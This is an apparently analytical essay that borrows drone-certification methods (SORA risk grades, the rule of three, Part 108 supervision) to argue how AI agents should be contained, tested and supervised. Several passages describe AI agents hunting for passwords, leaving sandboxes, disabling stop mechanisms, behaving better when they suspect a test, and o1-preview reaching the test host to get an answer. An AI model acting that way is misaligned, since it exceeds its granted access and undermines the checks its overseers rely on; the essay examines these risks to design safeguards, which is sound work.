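Traficom concludes that basic containment is enough even in this case. The margin is smaller than it looks, because SORA's target of one per billion hours covers all collisions, and the result would be 2.75 without the final 10%.

Now suppose the drone always headed for the airliners and stayed among them for an hour. It would be no more likely to escape, but the 0.25 and the 0.011 would both become 1, and the rate would rise 364-fold, to 100 fatal collisions per billion hours.

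An AI agent can behave much more like this second drone. If it lacks permission to finish its task, it may look for another way, even without intending any harm. It often needs a password, an access token or an account with wider rights, and these are among the most dangerous things it could find. Suppose one of 10,000 files contains an administrator's password. An agent that opens a wrong file at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening that one, while an agent searching for a password may find it almost every time.

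The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on its o1 models, describes a similar case from a cybersecurity test. The program that o1-preview was supposed to attack had failed to start, and the model gained access to the system running the test and used it to get the answer.

A company could weaken a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, and measure how often a model leaves it. Suppose one model left it in 40% of test scenarios and another in 4%.

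These rates would be useful for comparing the two models, but they would not show how often a sound sandbox would fail, and models that suspect a test may behave differently in real work. The first model left the sandbox ten times as often as the second. Among drones, a tenfold difference in the rate of losing control separates one SAIL from the next. A company that replaces the model inside an agent should therefore not assume the new model deserves the old one's grade.

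Most of the harm from an agent's departures could come from the few that have a purpose, even though most may be ordinary accidents, such as a mistyped folder name, that fit SORA's assumption well enough. In the password example, if only one departure in 100 were a search that always succeeded, searches would find the password about 100 times as often as accidents did. For agents, it makes more sense to score the adjacent area by the most damaging thing within reach than by an average.

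The adjacent area is also harder to draw for an agent. A drone's top speed limits how far it can get in three minutes, but an agent with a network connection can reach a computer on another continent almost as quickly as one in the next room. Its reach has to be limited by the connections and accounts it can use.

### When two barriers count as one

Deliberate interference also makes independent backups less reliable. A European standard requires a drone's flight termination system to be independent of its other systems, so that one fault is less likely to disable both. But according to iTeh Standards' *Means to terminate flight, requirements, and verification*, the standard leaves out IT security, so it covers systems that fail together by accident but not someone disabling one of them on purpose.

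An agent might do that if the stop mechanism kept it from finishing a task. In the worst case, two barriers are no better than the stronger one alone. Traficom's calculation for enhanced containment multiplied one departure per 10,000 hours by a backup that fails one time in a hundred, which gives one escape per million hours. If a drone left its volume only when the backup would also fail, there would be one escape per 10,000 hours, a hundred times the calculated rate.

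An AI company should therefore get credit for a second barrier only if it has tested the two barriers together against an agent with a strong reason to get past them. It should repeat the test for each new model, because a barrier that stopped last year's agent may not stop a more capable one. This differs from a drone tether, which will hold next year's drone as well as today's if the two have the same weight and power.

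### How far trust can replace containment

SORA's trade suits a new agent reasonably well. Nobody knows how often the agent will go wrong, so the company keeps it behind strong barriers while it does useful work and builds a track record. The "not allowed" cells are worth copying too. At SAIL II, no containment system is good enough for a flight beside a crowd of over 400,000. Similarly, a company shouldn't connect an untested agent to a hospital's medication system, however good the agent's stop mechanism is. As with drones, someone outside the company would also have to verify the barriers before they counted as high containment.

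The reverse trade, weakening containment because of a good record, is much riskier. A drone that rarely loses control is no better at breaking a tether than an unreliable one, but the skill that lets an agent complete more tasks may also help it get around a barrier. A company that relaxed containment as its agents' success rates rose could end up containing its most capable agents least.

A record of no escapes from behind strong barriers is also ambiguous, because the agent may never have tried to leave or may have tried and failed. The company can partly distinguish the two by counting blocked attempts as well as escapes, just as EASA counts a flight termination as a loss of control even if the drone lands harmlessly. An agent that has made no attempts in 10,000 tasks has a better record than one that has made 50 failed attempts, but the first agent may never have been given a task that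 gave it a reason to leave.

Strong containment need not hold back an agent that has earned more freedom, because the company can expand the agent's zone without weakening its boundary. If the refund agent does well for several months, the company could let it pay up to $250 without asking and make 200 payments between checks instead of 50. The payment system would still enforce a hard limit, and the agent would still have no control over the mechanism that cuts off its access.

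## Operational evidence: what a safe record can show

Operational evidence is data from tests and real operations, offered as proof that a system is reliable enough to be given a permission. A company relies on it when, after several good months, it raises the amount its AI agent can refund. Drone authorities also accept such records, but they specify how long a record must be, which flights count towards it and what makes it expire.

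Authorities weigh operational evidence alongside evidence about the design, and the two show different things. For the suburban drone's parachute, a wiring diagram can show that it would still open if the main battery died. Test drops can show that it opens at low height and in strong wind, and two years of deliveries can show how often it opens by mistake. Each source also has limits. Engineers who analyse a design miss the faults nobody thought of, test crews fly only in the conditions they chose, and a drone in ordinary service may never meet the weather that would bring it down.

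### Flight hours in place of paperwork

Under SORA, designers mostly justify their drones through analysis and documents. Version 2.5 added an alternative that EASA calls the functional-test-based approach. The designer flies the drone for a set number of hours without a failure, and operators can then use the result to meet some of the 17 safety objectives.

The number of hours depends on the assumed rate of losing control at each SAIL. EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) to Proposed MoC Light-UAS 2510-01 SAIL V and VI*, a set of replies to comments on a draft design standard, gives the rates for the two highest SAILs. Britain's version of the method is in the UK CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E*.

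| SAIL | Highest rate of losing control | Failure-free hours, EU | Failure-free hours, UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Once per 10 hours | 30 | 30 |
| II | Once per 100 hours | 300 | 300 |
| III | Once per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| IV | Once per 10,000 hours | Not feasible | 30,000 |
| V | Once per 100,000 hours | Not feasible | No figure |
| VI | Once per million hours | Not feasible | Not feasible |

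The hours count only if the test flights resemble the operation the drone will later perform. EASA requires test flights at the limits of what the operator intends, which might mean the strongest wind and the heaviest parcel. The test crew must follow the same procedures and have the same training as the operator's crew, and mechanics must maintain the drone in the same way. The designer must also test a reasonable number of aircraft, and can use those that have flown longest to set limits on parts that wear out. If no motor in the test fleet has run for more than 800 hours, for example, the tests cannot justify leaving one in service for 2,000.

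An operator can also earn a higher grade through its own flights. In EASA's example, an operator with a SAIL II authorisation flies over places with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours without losing control, it could move to SAIL III and fly over places with up to 5,000, with everything else unchanged. The tenfold drop in the rate of losing control offsets the tenfold rise in the number of people below.

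This route does not cover new kinds of flight. If the denser suburb has tall buildings that block the radio link, the operator must address that hazard separately, through tests or analysis. Operators may pool their hours only if they can show that their drones, procedures and training are equivalent.

### The rule of three

The hours in the table come from a result that statisticians call the rule of three. Suppose a drone has the same small chance, p, of losing control in every hour. The chance that it flies n hours without losing control is:

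(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would make the record less than 5% likely. The expression equals 0.05 when pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. The highest value of p that survives is therefore:

p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 hours without a loss of control, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is one loss of control per 1,000 hours, the SAIL III rate. Lowering that bound to one per million hours takes about three million hours without a loss of control. A single drone would have to fly continuously for 342 years, and a fleet of 100 drones flying eight hours a day would need about ten years.

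The 95% means that a drone exactly at the SAIL III limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and a worse drone has a smaller chance. It does not mean that a drone that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how many bad drones people submit for testing.

A drone must be much more reliable than SAIL III requires to be likely to pass the test. One that is twice as reliable will pass only 22% of the time, and one that is ten times as reliable will pass 74% of the time.

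One failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so 4,700 hours with one loss of control would support the same bound as 3,000 hours with none. EASA, however, assumes no failures in its figures. The UK CAA requires the designer to find the root cause of any loss of control during the tests. If the designer then changes the drone, an analysis must establish whether the earlier hours still count, and the designer may have to fly the whole programme again.

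Finding the cause of each failure also stops designers from restarting the test until they get a clean run. A drone exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of a clean run on each attempt, but a 64% chance of at least one in 20 attempts. A designer who kept restarting could then present that run as if it were the only one.

The arithmetic rests on three assumptions. Each hour must be an independent trial that gives new information. The drone must stay the same throughout. The conditions must represent those in which the drone will later fly, because an operator can learn little about ice from 3,000 clean hours in summer.

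### Why testing cannot prove very low rates

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) notes that critical airliner functions such as flight control must fail no more than once per billion hours. By the rule of three, proving that through testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected the idea of having separate teams write versions of the same program and multiplying the versions' failure rates to estimate how often they all fail together. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, so three versions that each fail once per 1,000 hours fail together far more often than the once per billion hours that multiplication gives.

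In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini calculated what a clean record predicts. Someone who knows only that a system has run for 3,000 hours without a failure should expect only about an even chance that it will run another 3,000 hours without one. Anyone much more confident than that must be relying on something besides the record, such as knowledge of how the system works.

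EASA relies on design evidence for the highest grades. At SAIL V, its proposed standard divides the permitted rate of losing control into pieces that engineers can analyse one at a time. EASA assumes that technical failures cause a tenth of all losses of control, and that ten different failures share that tenth equally:

1/100,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000 per hour

Testing a part against that limit would take 30 million hours, so no designer could do it. Engineers have to work out whether the part meets the limit from what they know about the components and how they fit together.

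That calculation also depends on guesses. Several commenters called EASA's limits arbitrary. Because drones are more automated than crewed aircraft, the agency accepts that technical failures may cause more than a tenth of drones' losses of control, but it says nobody has data to support a different share. It took the figure of ten failures from small crewed aircraft. It intends to review both numbers when drones have produced more accident data, so even the design route needs service history to correct it.

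A safe record is also harder to interpret for software. Running a motor for more hours reveals more about when it will wear out, but software doesn't wear out. It fails whenever it receives an input that its programmers handled wrongly, and it may run for years before that happens. The UK CAA therefore warns that counting hours may not give an accurate picture of software. It suggests methods that examine the program itself, such as model checking, which searches the states a program can reach for dangerous ones.

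For AI components, evidence from the design may not be available either. EASA told commenters that its proposed standard does not give enough guidance for showing that an AI component meets the safety objectives, and it advises designers who want to use one to talk to the agency early. When people cannot inspect a design well, they have to rely more on the operating record, so the weaknesses of records matter more for AI agents than for most drones.

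### How drone operators have built their records

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, collected evidence in stages, a method it describes as "crawl-walk-run". It let companies fly limited operations, gathered data from them and then allowed more. An early trial programme led to one called BEYOND, and expanded waivers let some companies routinely fly drones beyond the pilot's sight.

BEYOND's first phase ran from 2020 to 2025. In August 2026 the FAA announced a second phase, with eight new participants from state, local, tribal and territorial governments (Daleo, 2026, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*). The second phase will cover flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders, and the FAA is changing how it measures performance. These flights are harder than most deliveries, so a good record from the first phase would be only partial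 evidence about them.

GAO counted more than 1,000 waivers, which show how often the FAA judged a plan safe enough to approve, but not how safely the drones then flew. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of failures and the number of hours flown.

The Dutch operators surveyed by Franken and colleagues reported one fly-away in 1,411,183 hours. With one event, the upper bound on the rate is about 4.7 divided by the hours, or 3.4 fly-aways per million hours. JARUS assumes 100 per million, about 30 times more, so chance alone cannot explain the gap.

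However, the bound applies only to the average across the 41 operators. Suppose one of them flew an unusual drone for 5,000 hours without a fly-away. That operator's record alone would rule out only fly-away rates above one per 1,667 hours, a higher rate than JARUS assumes. Pooling all the operators' hours would make this one look as safe as the rest without evidence that it was.

Companies also count different things. According to the trade site Unmanned Airspace, DJI's results for its Dock 1 product cover 5.4 million flights. Those flights would total 1.8 million hours if they averaged 20 minutes, but 450,000 hours if they averaged five. The upper bound on any failure rate per hour would therefore differ by a factor of four.

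The same conversion shows how little a delivery company can prove about deaths. Suppose a company has made a million ten-minute deliveries without killing anyone. It has flown about 167,000 hours, so the upper bound on its death rate is 18 per million hours, compared with SORA's target of one. It would need 18 million deliveries without a death to show that it met the target. The company may well be safe already, but better evidence would be how often it loses control of a drone and what lies below when it does.

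### When a good record stops counting

Most drones fly in Europe's open category, within sight of the pilot, and their owners have a lot of experience with them. EASA says operators who want to fly in the specific category "cannot automatically take credit" for data from open-category flights, because the operations differ and the risk is likely to be higher.

A safe record within the pilot's sight may not show that a drone is safe beyond it, partly because the pilot can see and correct the drone's errors. When a drone drifts towards a tree and the pilot steers it away, the flight ends safely and nobody records a failure. The clean record therefore reflects the pilot's corrections as well as the drone's performance. Once the drone is out of sight, the same drift could end in a crash.

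AI agents often begin under similar supervision. Suppose staff review every refund an agent proposes before it is paid, and in 3,000 refunds no customer receives the wrong amount. That record supports a bound of one error per 1,000 for the agent and staff together. If staff rejected 12 wrong proposals along the way, the agent working alone would have made an error about once in 250 refunds. A company that wants to use the supervised period as evidence about the agent alone has to log the agent's proposals as well as the refunds paid.

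A software update can also make a safe record less useful as evidence. In December 2024 two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed on the same day at the company's test site in Pendleton, Oregon. According to the NTSB, a software update had made the drones' lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, more prone to false readings in rain. The false readings indicated that the drones had landed, so the software cut the motors in mid-air.

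Neither hours flown before the update nor hours flown after it in dry weather could have revealed this fault. The accidents also violated the assumption of independence. Both drones ran the same software and flew in the same rain, so the two accidents were effectively one fault counted twice. If the day had been dry and both had stayed in the air, their flights would likewise have been weaker evidence of safety than two independent flights.

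### Copies of an agent are not separate trials

Copies of an AI agent can be identical, whereas two drones of the same type differ at least in their wear and manufacturing flaws. If 1,000 copies work at the same time, the company can report 3,000 clean hours in three hours, but it would be wrong to apply the rule of three to that total without looking at what the copies did.

Suppose the company tests the refund agent on 3,000 requests, made by changing the names and amounts in 30 templates. If the agent treats every request from a template the same way, the company has run closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the upper bound on the error rate is 10% rather than 0.1%. To learn more, the company needs requests that differ in more than names and amounts.

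Some faults also appear only when an event affects every copy at once. An agent that misunderstands a new tax rule will handle refunds correctly until the rule takes effect, and then every copy will make the same mistake. No amount of data from before then would have shown the problem.

The rule of three assumes that failures are accidents that occur at a steady rate, and deliberate attacks break that assumption more badly. A fraudster who discovers that a certain phrase makes the agent pay twice can send it a thousand times in an hour and tell others about it. The past failure rate is then almost useless for predicting the future one. Drones face jammers and thieves too, but few people can profit from making a delivery drone fall, whereas anyone with an email address may be able to try to trick a refund agent.

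### Records that outlast the model

Companies replace AI models within months. Bolck, Vollenweider and colleagues write in *LINA's testing infrastructure enables AI to take-off in unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs)* that AI in aviation also changes in months, while certification takes years. They want test sites that can produce evidence quickly and repeatedly.

How much this matters depends on the rate the company wants to prove. Suppose the refund agent makes 500 payments a day and staff check them all:

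| Highest acceptable error rate | Clean payments needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 600 days |

If the company changes the model every 90 days, it can easily prove the first rate. Proving the second would take about two months, leaving a month to benefit from the result. The company could never prove the third, because it would change the model long before the count was complete.

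Applying the British rule about design changes means working out which earlier hours are still valid, and a drone engineer can often do that. A new propeller affects lift and vibration but not the radio, so the radio's test hours still count. An AI model usually can't be divided into changed and unchanged parts in this way. The same network reads the customer's message, decides whether a refund is due and writes the payment instruction, and retraining can change how it does all three. A company should therefore assume that a new model starts with zero valid hours unless someone can show otherwise.

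A change of model has less effect on evidence about the parts around it. If the payment system has refused every attempt to exceed $300, and nobody has altered that system, its record mostly still applies after the change, though it may not if the new model is better at finding ways around the system. Even so, a company that keeps its limits in ordinary software will lose less evidence with each update than one that keeps them in the model's instructions.

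Smaller changes, such as an edited prompt, a new tool or access to another folder, can also alter an agent's behaviour. A company that rents its model may not know when the supplier has changed it. A record should therefore name the exact version of everything the agent used. Without that information, the company cannot tell which system the record describes.

### Varied tasks and recognisable tests

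A drone's operating conditions form a fairly short list: wind, rain, temperature, load and radio signal. The conditions for an agent that reads whatever customers write are much harder to list, and small differences can matter. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes to the form of harmful requests made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying in 5–20% of cases.

The total number of tasks can therefore hide how little the company knows about some of them. Suppose an agent has paid 3,000 refunds correctly, but only ten were for more than $100. The upper bound on the error rate is about one in 1,000 for small refunds, but for large ones a rate of one in four would still fit the record.

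This is a problem for the plan to raise the agent's limit to $250, because the record comes mainly from refunds below $100. SORA's example of promotion from SAIL II to SAIL III avoids the problem because the drone keeps doing the same job over more people. The refund agent's equivalent would be handling more customers, not larger refunds.

To gather evidence about larger refunds, the company can let the agent propose them while a person decides without seeing the proposal. After 3,000 cases in which the agent proposed the right amount, the company would have evidence about the work it wants to hand over. It would have to check the cases where the agent and the person disagreed, since the person will sometimes be wrong.

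A more awkward problem is that the agent may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a drone behaves the same on a test range as on a delivery in the same weather. During tests, some AI models say they suspect they are being tested.

A model may suspect a test without behaving differently. But if it behaves better when it suspects one, running more tests that it suspects will not show how it behaves when it doesn't. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests without a failure, and the model voices suspicion in 90% of them. If the company trusts only the other 1,000, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. Even that bound may be too low, because the model could suspect a test without saying so.

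A company could gauge the extent of this problem by comparing how often its agent voices suspicion that it is being tested, in tests and in real work. If the two rates are similar, the tests probably resemble the work in this respect. If the agent voices suspicion in nearly every test and almost never on the job, the company should base its decisions on evidence from real work, done under limits tight enough to keep the harm from a failure tolerable.

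### Millions of runs that someone can replay

Agents have a great advantage over drones because they produce records faster than any aircraft can. If someone had checked all of the billion or more decisions that Anthropic's agents made in August 2026 and found no serious harm, that one month would have put the upper bound on the rate of serious harm at about three cases per billion decisions.

The rule of three applies only to trials in which a failure would have been noticed, so it can't be used on a log that nobody has examined. An agent's failures can be harder to notice than a drone crash, which usually leaves wreckage, because a message that gives a customer the wrong advice looks ordinary.

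A company can deal with this by checking a random sample. If reviewers examine 3,000 decisions and find no harmful ones, the bound on the rate of harmful decisions is one in 1,000. At that rate, a billion decisions could still include a million harmful ones. The sample has to be random, because transcripts that a monitor has flagged show only the kinds of trouble the monitor can recognise.

Reviewers also miss some harmful decisions. If they catch only 80%, they need to review 3,750 decisions instead of 3,000, and find no harm in any of them, to support the same bound. The company can estimate the percentage they catch by planting known examples, as it would to test a monitor.

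Replaying tasks may be even more valuable than counting them. A drone test crew can't fly through the same gust twice, but a company that has saved the documents, messages and account settings from an agent's task can restore them in an isolated environment and rerun the task as many times as it likes. The company can test a new model first on every task the old one failed, then on a large random sample of the tasks the old one completed.

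Companies can also cause problems on purpose to learn about rare events that would otherwise take years to occur. Under SORA, a drone operator can ask for credit, case by case, for induced-failure tests, in which something is deliberately broken to see whether the drone stays under control. EASA says authorities are still working out how to use these tests. Such a test may destroy a drone, but an agent's company can delete a file halfway through a task or give the agent a fraudulent invoice, then restore everything and try again.

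If the new agent asks the customer a question during a replay that the old one never asked, the log contains no answer, and someone has to invent one. The model may have been trained on records of the same incident, so it could pass the replay without being any safer in similar incidents. It may also detect that the replay is a test. Replays are therefore better for finding faults and comparing versions than for estimating how often an agent will fail next month.

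### A proposal to certify AI by sampling

In April 2026, Levy and Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem proposed a way to turn this kind of evidence into an official certificate. They argue that laws such as the EU's AI Act require risky systems to be acceptably safe without defining an acceptable failure rate or how to measure it.

In Levy and Perl's scheme, an authority first announces the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. They compare this to setting a speed limit. Engineers cannot derive the right number, because it depends on how much risk a society will tolerate. The developer then has to show that the system's failure rate stays within the limit.

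The second stage uses a statistical tool called RoMA. It takes an input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered versions, perhaps with glare or a scratched lens. For each version, it records the confidence score that the AI system gives its highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, the tool can calculate the chance that the system will choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the sample. A companion tool repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin of error. Neither tool needs access to the model's internals.

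There is some evidence that RoMA works on small systems. Researchers tested it on networks of 300 artificial neurons for avoiding collisions between aircraft, where a much slower method can calculate the exact answer. RoMA's estimates differed from the exact answer by less than 1%.

The method is harder to apply to language models, because their scores often did not follow a bell curve when researchers added random typing errors to sentences. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth in one comparison, but Levy and Perl accept that the method cannot support a formal certificate in such cases. They suggest narrowing the range of inputs, or replacing words with similar ones instead of adding typing errors, until the scores follow a bell curve. The resulting certificate would be valid, but only for conditions chosen partly because they were easy to certify, and it might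 not cover the typing errors that customers will still make.

Their main example, a car's automatic emergency brake, describes the steps without reporting any measurements. It also shows how demanding the numbers become. Levy and Perl set a limit of one failure per billion hours and calculate the margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that makes few assumptions but needs a great deal of data. At 99% confidence, even if the measured failure rate were zero, the number of photographs required would be:

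4.6 / (2 × 0.000000001²) ≈ 2.3 billion billion

Counting failure-free trials directly, as the rule of three does, would require 4.6 billion trials for the same confidence. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very conservative, but not that it makes their own example infeasible. The units also need converting, because the tool's failure rate is per photograph and the limit is per hour.

RoMA can estimate rates far lower than it could count because it assumes that the scores follow a bell curve. But one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the middle of the curve, and a few thousand samples cannot show whether the scores still follow it that far out. Butler and Finelli described the same problem, and RoMA uses an assumption about the curve's shape in place of the missing hours of testing.

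For agents, the method also measures only part of the danger. It covers random disturbances but excludes attacks by design, so it would not count the fraudster's phrase. And it assesses one answer at a time, while an agent's task may involve dozens. If each of 50 steps has a one in 1,000 chance of going wrong, nearly 5% of tasks will contain an error.

The first stage is more useful than the second, and it does not depend on RoMA. An authority, or the company's customers, could announce the acceptable error rate and the range of tasks before testing starts, so that the company couldn't choose a target its agent had already met. The certificate would lapse whenever the company changed the model, as Levy and Perl propose for any material update. For the refund agent, the target might be one wrong payment in 1,000, for refunds of up to $250 in any language the shop accepts. An outsider could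 then check 3,000 randomly chosen proposals after each model change. At 500 proposals a day, the agent would produce that many in six days.

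## Remote supervision and responsibility

Even a drone with a long safe record will sometimes fail in the air, and the outcome may then depend on who is following the flight and what that person can do. When nobody can see the drone, the crew supervises it over the command link, a two-way connection that usually runs by radio or a mobile network. The link carries commands to the drone and returns telemetry, which is data on its position, speed, battery charge and faults.

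### When the link fails

Hills, buildings and interference can cut the link at any time, so operators program a lost-link procedure before take-off. Typically, the autopilot waits a few seconds for the connection to return, then hovers, flies home or lands at a chosen spot. The crew cannot change the procedure once the link is lost, so it has to suit every point on the route. If the suburban drone flew straight home, for example, it might fly over a school that its planned route avoided.

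According to the FAA's summary, the proposed Part 108 would require operators to ensure "adequate communications coverage" and have procedures for losing contact. In *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, Duquette, a former aircraft dispatcher, objects that the proposal doesn't specify how much coverage is adequate. Duquette suggests a link that works more than 99% of the time and delays signals by no more than 250 milliseconds.

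A link that works 99% of the time can be down for 36 seconds in every flight hour. Thirty-six one-second gaps would hardly matter, but a single 36-second gap would use up 40% of the time the crew had to avoid the approaching aeroplane in the earlier example. A good rule would therefore limit the longest gap as well as the total downtime.

### Watching, intervening and being liable

A pilot who flies a drone within sight can watch and correct it, and is responsible for the result. Remote operation can separate watching, correcting and responsibility. A customer who tracks a parcel on a map can watch the drone but not steer it. A technician with a stop button and no telemetry can intervene but won't know when to. A company may be liable for a crash that none of its staff foresaw.

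Liability works mainly before the flight, by giving the company a reason to buy a better link or hire more staff. It can't stop a drone that is already heading for a crane, so a regulator shouldn't accept insurance in place of the power to intervene.

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) sorts automated tasks by whether a pilot has to watch and whether a pilot could take over:

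| Category | Automation can do the task | Pilot must watch | Pilot can do the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

The categories apply to individual tasks, so one drone might have autonomous collision avoidance and supervised landing. Autonomous tasks have the strictest requirements, since the automation must respond properly in all possible conditions because nobody can step in.

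When a drone loses its link, the pilot cannot take over any of its tasks until contact returns, even those designed to allow it. Operators should therefore test lost-link procedures as strictly as they test autonomous functions, even if a person supervises nearly every flight.

Watching may be the least dependable of the three for AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. Engineers can check each instrument that produces a drone's telemetry, but much of what a supervisor knows about an agent's reasons comes from text the model itself wrote. A company that doubts this text can still rely on a payment system that blocks large refunds, because the block works whether or not anyone understands the agent.

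### One person, many drones

Drone delivery would be expensive if every drone needed its own supervisor. According to Nilsson, Part 108 would let one flight coordinator oversee several drones, but no more than the coordinator can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. The manufacturer would state the maximum number in its operating instructions, according to a guide to the proposal by the drone news site DroneXL (2025). The FAA would individually evaluate plans to fly several drones at once.

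Suppose a coordinator oversees 20 drones, and each needs three minutes of help once every 10 flight hours. The coordinator then gets two requests an hour and spends six minutes on them, or 10% of the time, so about one request in ten has to wait. With 100 drones, about half the requests would have to wait.

These averages assume that the drones get into trouble independently. If a thunderstorm affects all 20 at once, the last one waits 57 minutes, which is longer than many small drones can stay in the air. The number of drones one coordinator can safely supervise therefore depends heavily on what a drone does while it waits. A coordinator could probably handle all 20 in a storm if they can land safely on their own, but not if half of them need guidance.

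Remote supervisors may also be out of practice when the work gets hard. The FAA warns that automation can reduce a pilot's workload in normal flight but increase it when something fails, and that pilots who rarely do a task by hand may lose the skill.

Software makes some of this easier. If a new refund policy confuses 50 agents at once, they will probably all ask the same question. The supervisor can then answer it once or pause them all with one command, though a wrong answer would also reach all 50.

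### From a licensed pilot to a responsible company

Under Part 107, the person flying the drone must pass a knowledge test and hold a certificate. Part 108 would replace that pilot with two roles. The operations supervisor would be responsible for the overall safety and security of the company's flights, including staff training and compliance with the rules. Flight coordinators would oversee the flights directly and intervene if necessary. Both would undergo security checks, which might include fingerprints and criminal records, but the FAA would not require either to hold a pilot certificate.

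According to DroneXL, coordinators would need at least five hours' experience with the same make and model of drone in the past 12 months, and could work no more than 14 hours a day or 50 hours a week. They could use buttons or a touchscreen to give simple commands, such as a new altitude or heading, but would have no joystick.

Summaries of the proposal differ on whether every operator would need a coordinator. The NAAA, which represents agricultural pilots, says all operators would need both roles. According to DroneXL, operators would need a coordinator only if the manufacturer's instructions called for one. If DroneXL is right, some drones could fly with only automatic systems tracking them.

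Operators could also buy services from automated data service providers, companies that supply traffic information or plan routes to keep drones apart. The FAA would approve and regulate these providers, and an operator could act as its own provider. An outside provider is one more company whose mistake could cause a crash. Under the FAA's automation framework, a single "system integrator" must take responsibility for the entire aircraft system, including third-party services.

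The FAA argues in its proposal, which DroneXL quotes, that responsibility should move from individuals to organisations because drones increasingly rely on technology instead of human intervention. Commercial UAV News, a trade site, adds that with thousands of fast-moving drones in the air, a human pilot would only delay decisions that software has to make at once. Another reason for the change is that the company decides how many drones each person oversees and how much to spend on maintenance, and punishing a pilot for the results would not change those decisions.

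If technology replaces the pilot, there has to be good evidence that the technology is reliable. DroneXL reports that a drone would need 150 hours of test flights without a failure that leads to an unsafe condition. By the rule of three, such a record rules out only failure rates above one per 50 hours. Most of the assurance would therefore have to come from the industry standards that manufacturers declare they meet.

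The article in Commercial UAV News also makes the main objection, that the proposal drifts towards self-regulation, and compares this to the treatment of banks before the 2008 financial crisis. Other critics focus on competence. Pilot Institute, which sells pilot training and so has an interest in the matter, points out that airline dispatchers need 200 hours of training and a certificate. In an October report, DroneXL (2025) describes its proposal that coordinators hold the existing drone pilot certificate and pass an extra written exam on autonomous flight. Duquette complains that supervisors and coordinators need only be "familiar" with airspace restrictions, with no standard for proving it.

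The University of Notre Dame's Drone Response Lab argues in its *Comments on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* that the proposal seems to presume near-total autonomy, while many emergency flights rely on a human pilot who makes critical adjustments in real time. The researchers want the rule to allow for both.

The critics have a stronger case for requiring certificates than for requiring manual controls. A coordinator responsible for 20 drones can't fly one by hand without neglecting the other 19, though a search team with a single drone may well need manual control. A certificate would be useful in either job, both because it requires an exam and because it makes an unsafe flight easier to refuse. A licensed pilot who refuses may lose the job but keeps a qualification that other employers recognise, while a coordinator whose only qualification comes from the employer has more to lose.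 Part 108 would preserve some individual accountability by requiring operators to record the names of the staff assigned to each flight, but this record would not make refusing easier.

### Who operates an AI agent?

Suppose an AI company trains the model behind the refund agent, a shop deploys the agent, and a payment company supplies the tool that moves the money. The AI company is like a drone manufacturer, the shop is like the operator, and the payment company is like a traffic data provider. By Part 108's logic, the shop should be responsible for a wrong refund because it chose the task, gave the agent access and can switch it off.

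This is fair only if the AI company gives the shop the information it needs. A drone manufacturer would have to supply operating instructions with limits and approved uses, and would remain responsible for the design's continued safety. An AI company could similarly state which tasks its model suits and how many agents one person can supervise, and give notice before it changes the model. If the company changed the model without notice, it should answer for the resulting errors.

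Who counts as the operator also depends on what each company does. If the AI company sells a finished refund service, runs it on its own servers and sets its limits, it is the operator, and the shop is more like someone who orders a delivery. The agent can't be the operator. The FAA tells designers to treat automation as a tool and to avoid words such as "teaming" and "assistant", which can mislead people about what a system can do.

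*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) separates the roles of developer, deployer and user, and adds one for anyone who fine-tunes a model (trains it further) or builds software around it. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside the model, though controls outside it may survive. Under the FAA's framework, a manufacturer's responsibility can pass to whoever modifies the system, and a similar rule would suit fine-tuning. A shop that fine-tuned its refund agent would then be responsible for the altered model as well as for its use.

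Existing AI rules often cover only the manufacturer. Ansari examined European, American and British rules or guidelines that set thresholds for the computing power used to train a model (the American one is no longer in force), and found that none of these thresholds creates a duty that applies while the model is running. Ansari also cites work concluding that the EU's AI Act leaves largely unresolved who is accountable for harm after deployment. Part 108, by contrast, would put many of its main duties on the operator.

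### A payment interrupted halfway

Suppose a customer returns a $200 coat. The supervisor approves the refund, and the agent marks the order as refunded in the shop's records. The agent then loses contact with the supervisor before it has sent the payment request to the payment system.

If the agent stops immediately, the records will show a refund that the customer never received, and the shop may not notice until the customer complains. Stopping before the first step or after the second would have been better. In this case, the agent should finish the payment, because the supervisor has already approved it and nothing about it has changed.

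It is worse for the agent to stop after it has sent the instruction but before the payment system has replied. If the same fault blocks the reply, the agent has no confirmation that the customer received the money. Sending the instruction again might pay the customer $400. The usual solution is to give each refund a unique reference number, so that the payment system ignores a second instruction with the same number. The agent can then safely try again when the connection returns.

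A lost-link procedure for this agent could let it complete refunds that already have approval and require it to undo any others it has begun. It would start nothing new, not even refunds under $100 that it could normally pay on its own. If contact did not return within ten minutes, the payment system would cut off the agent's access.

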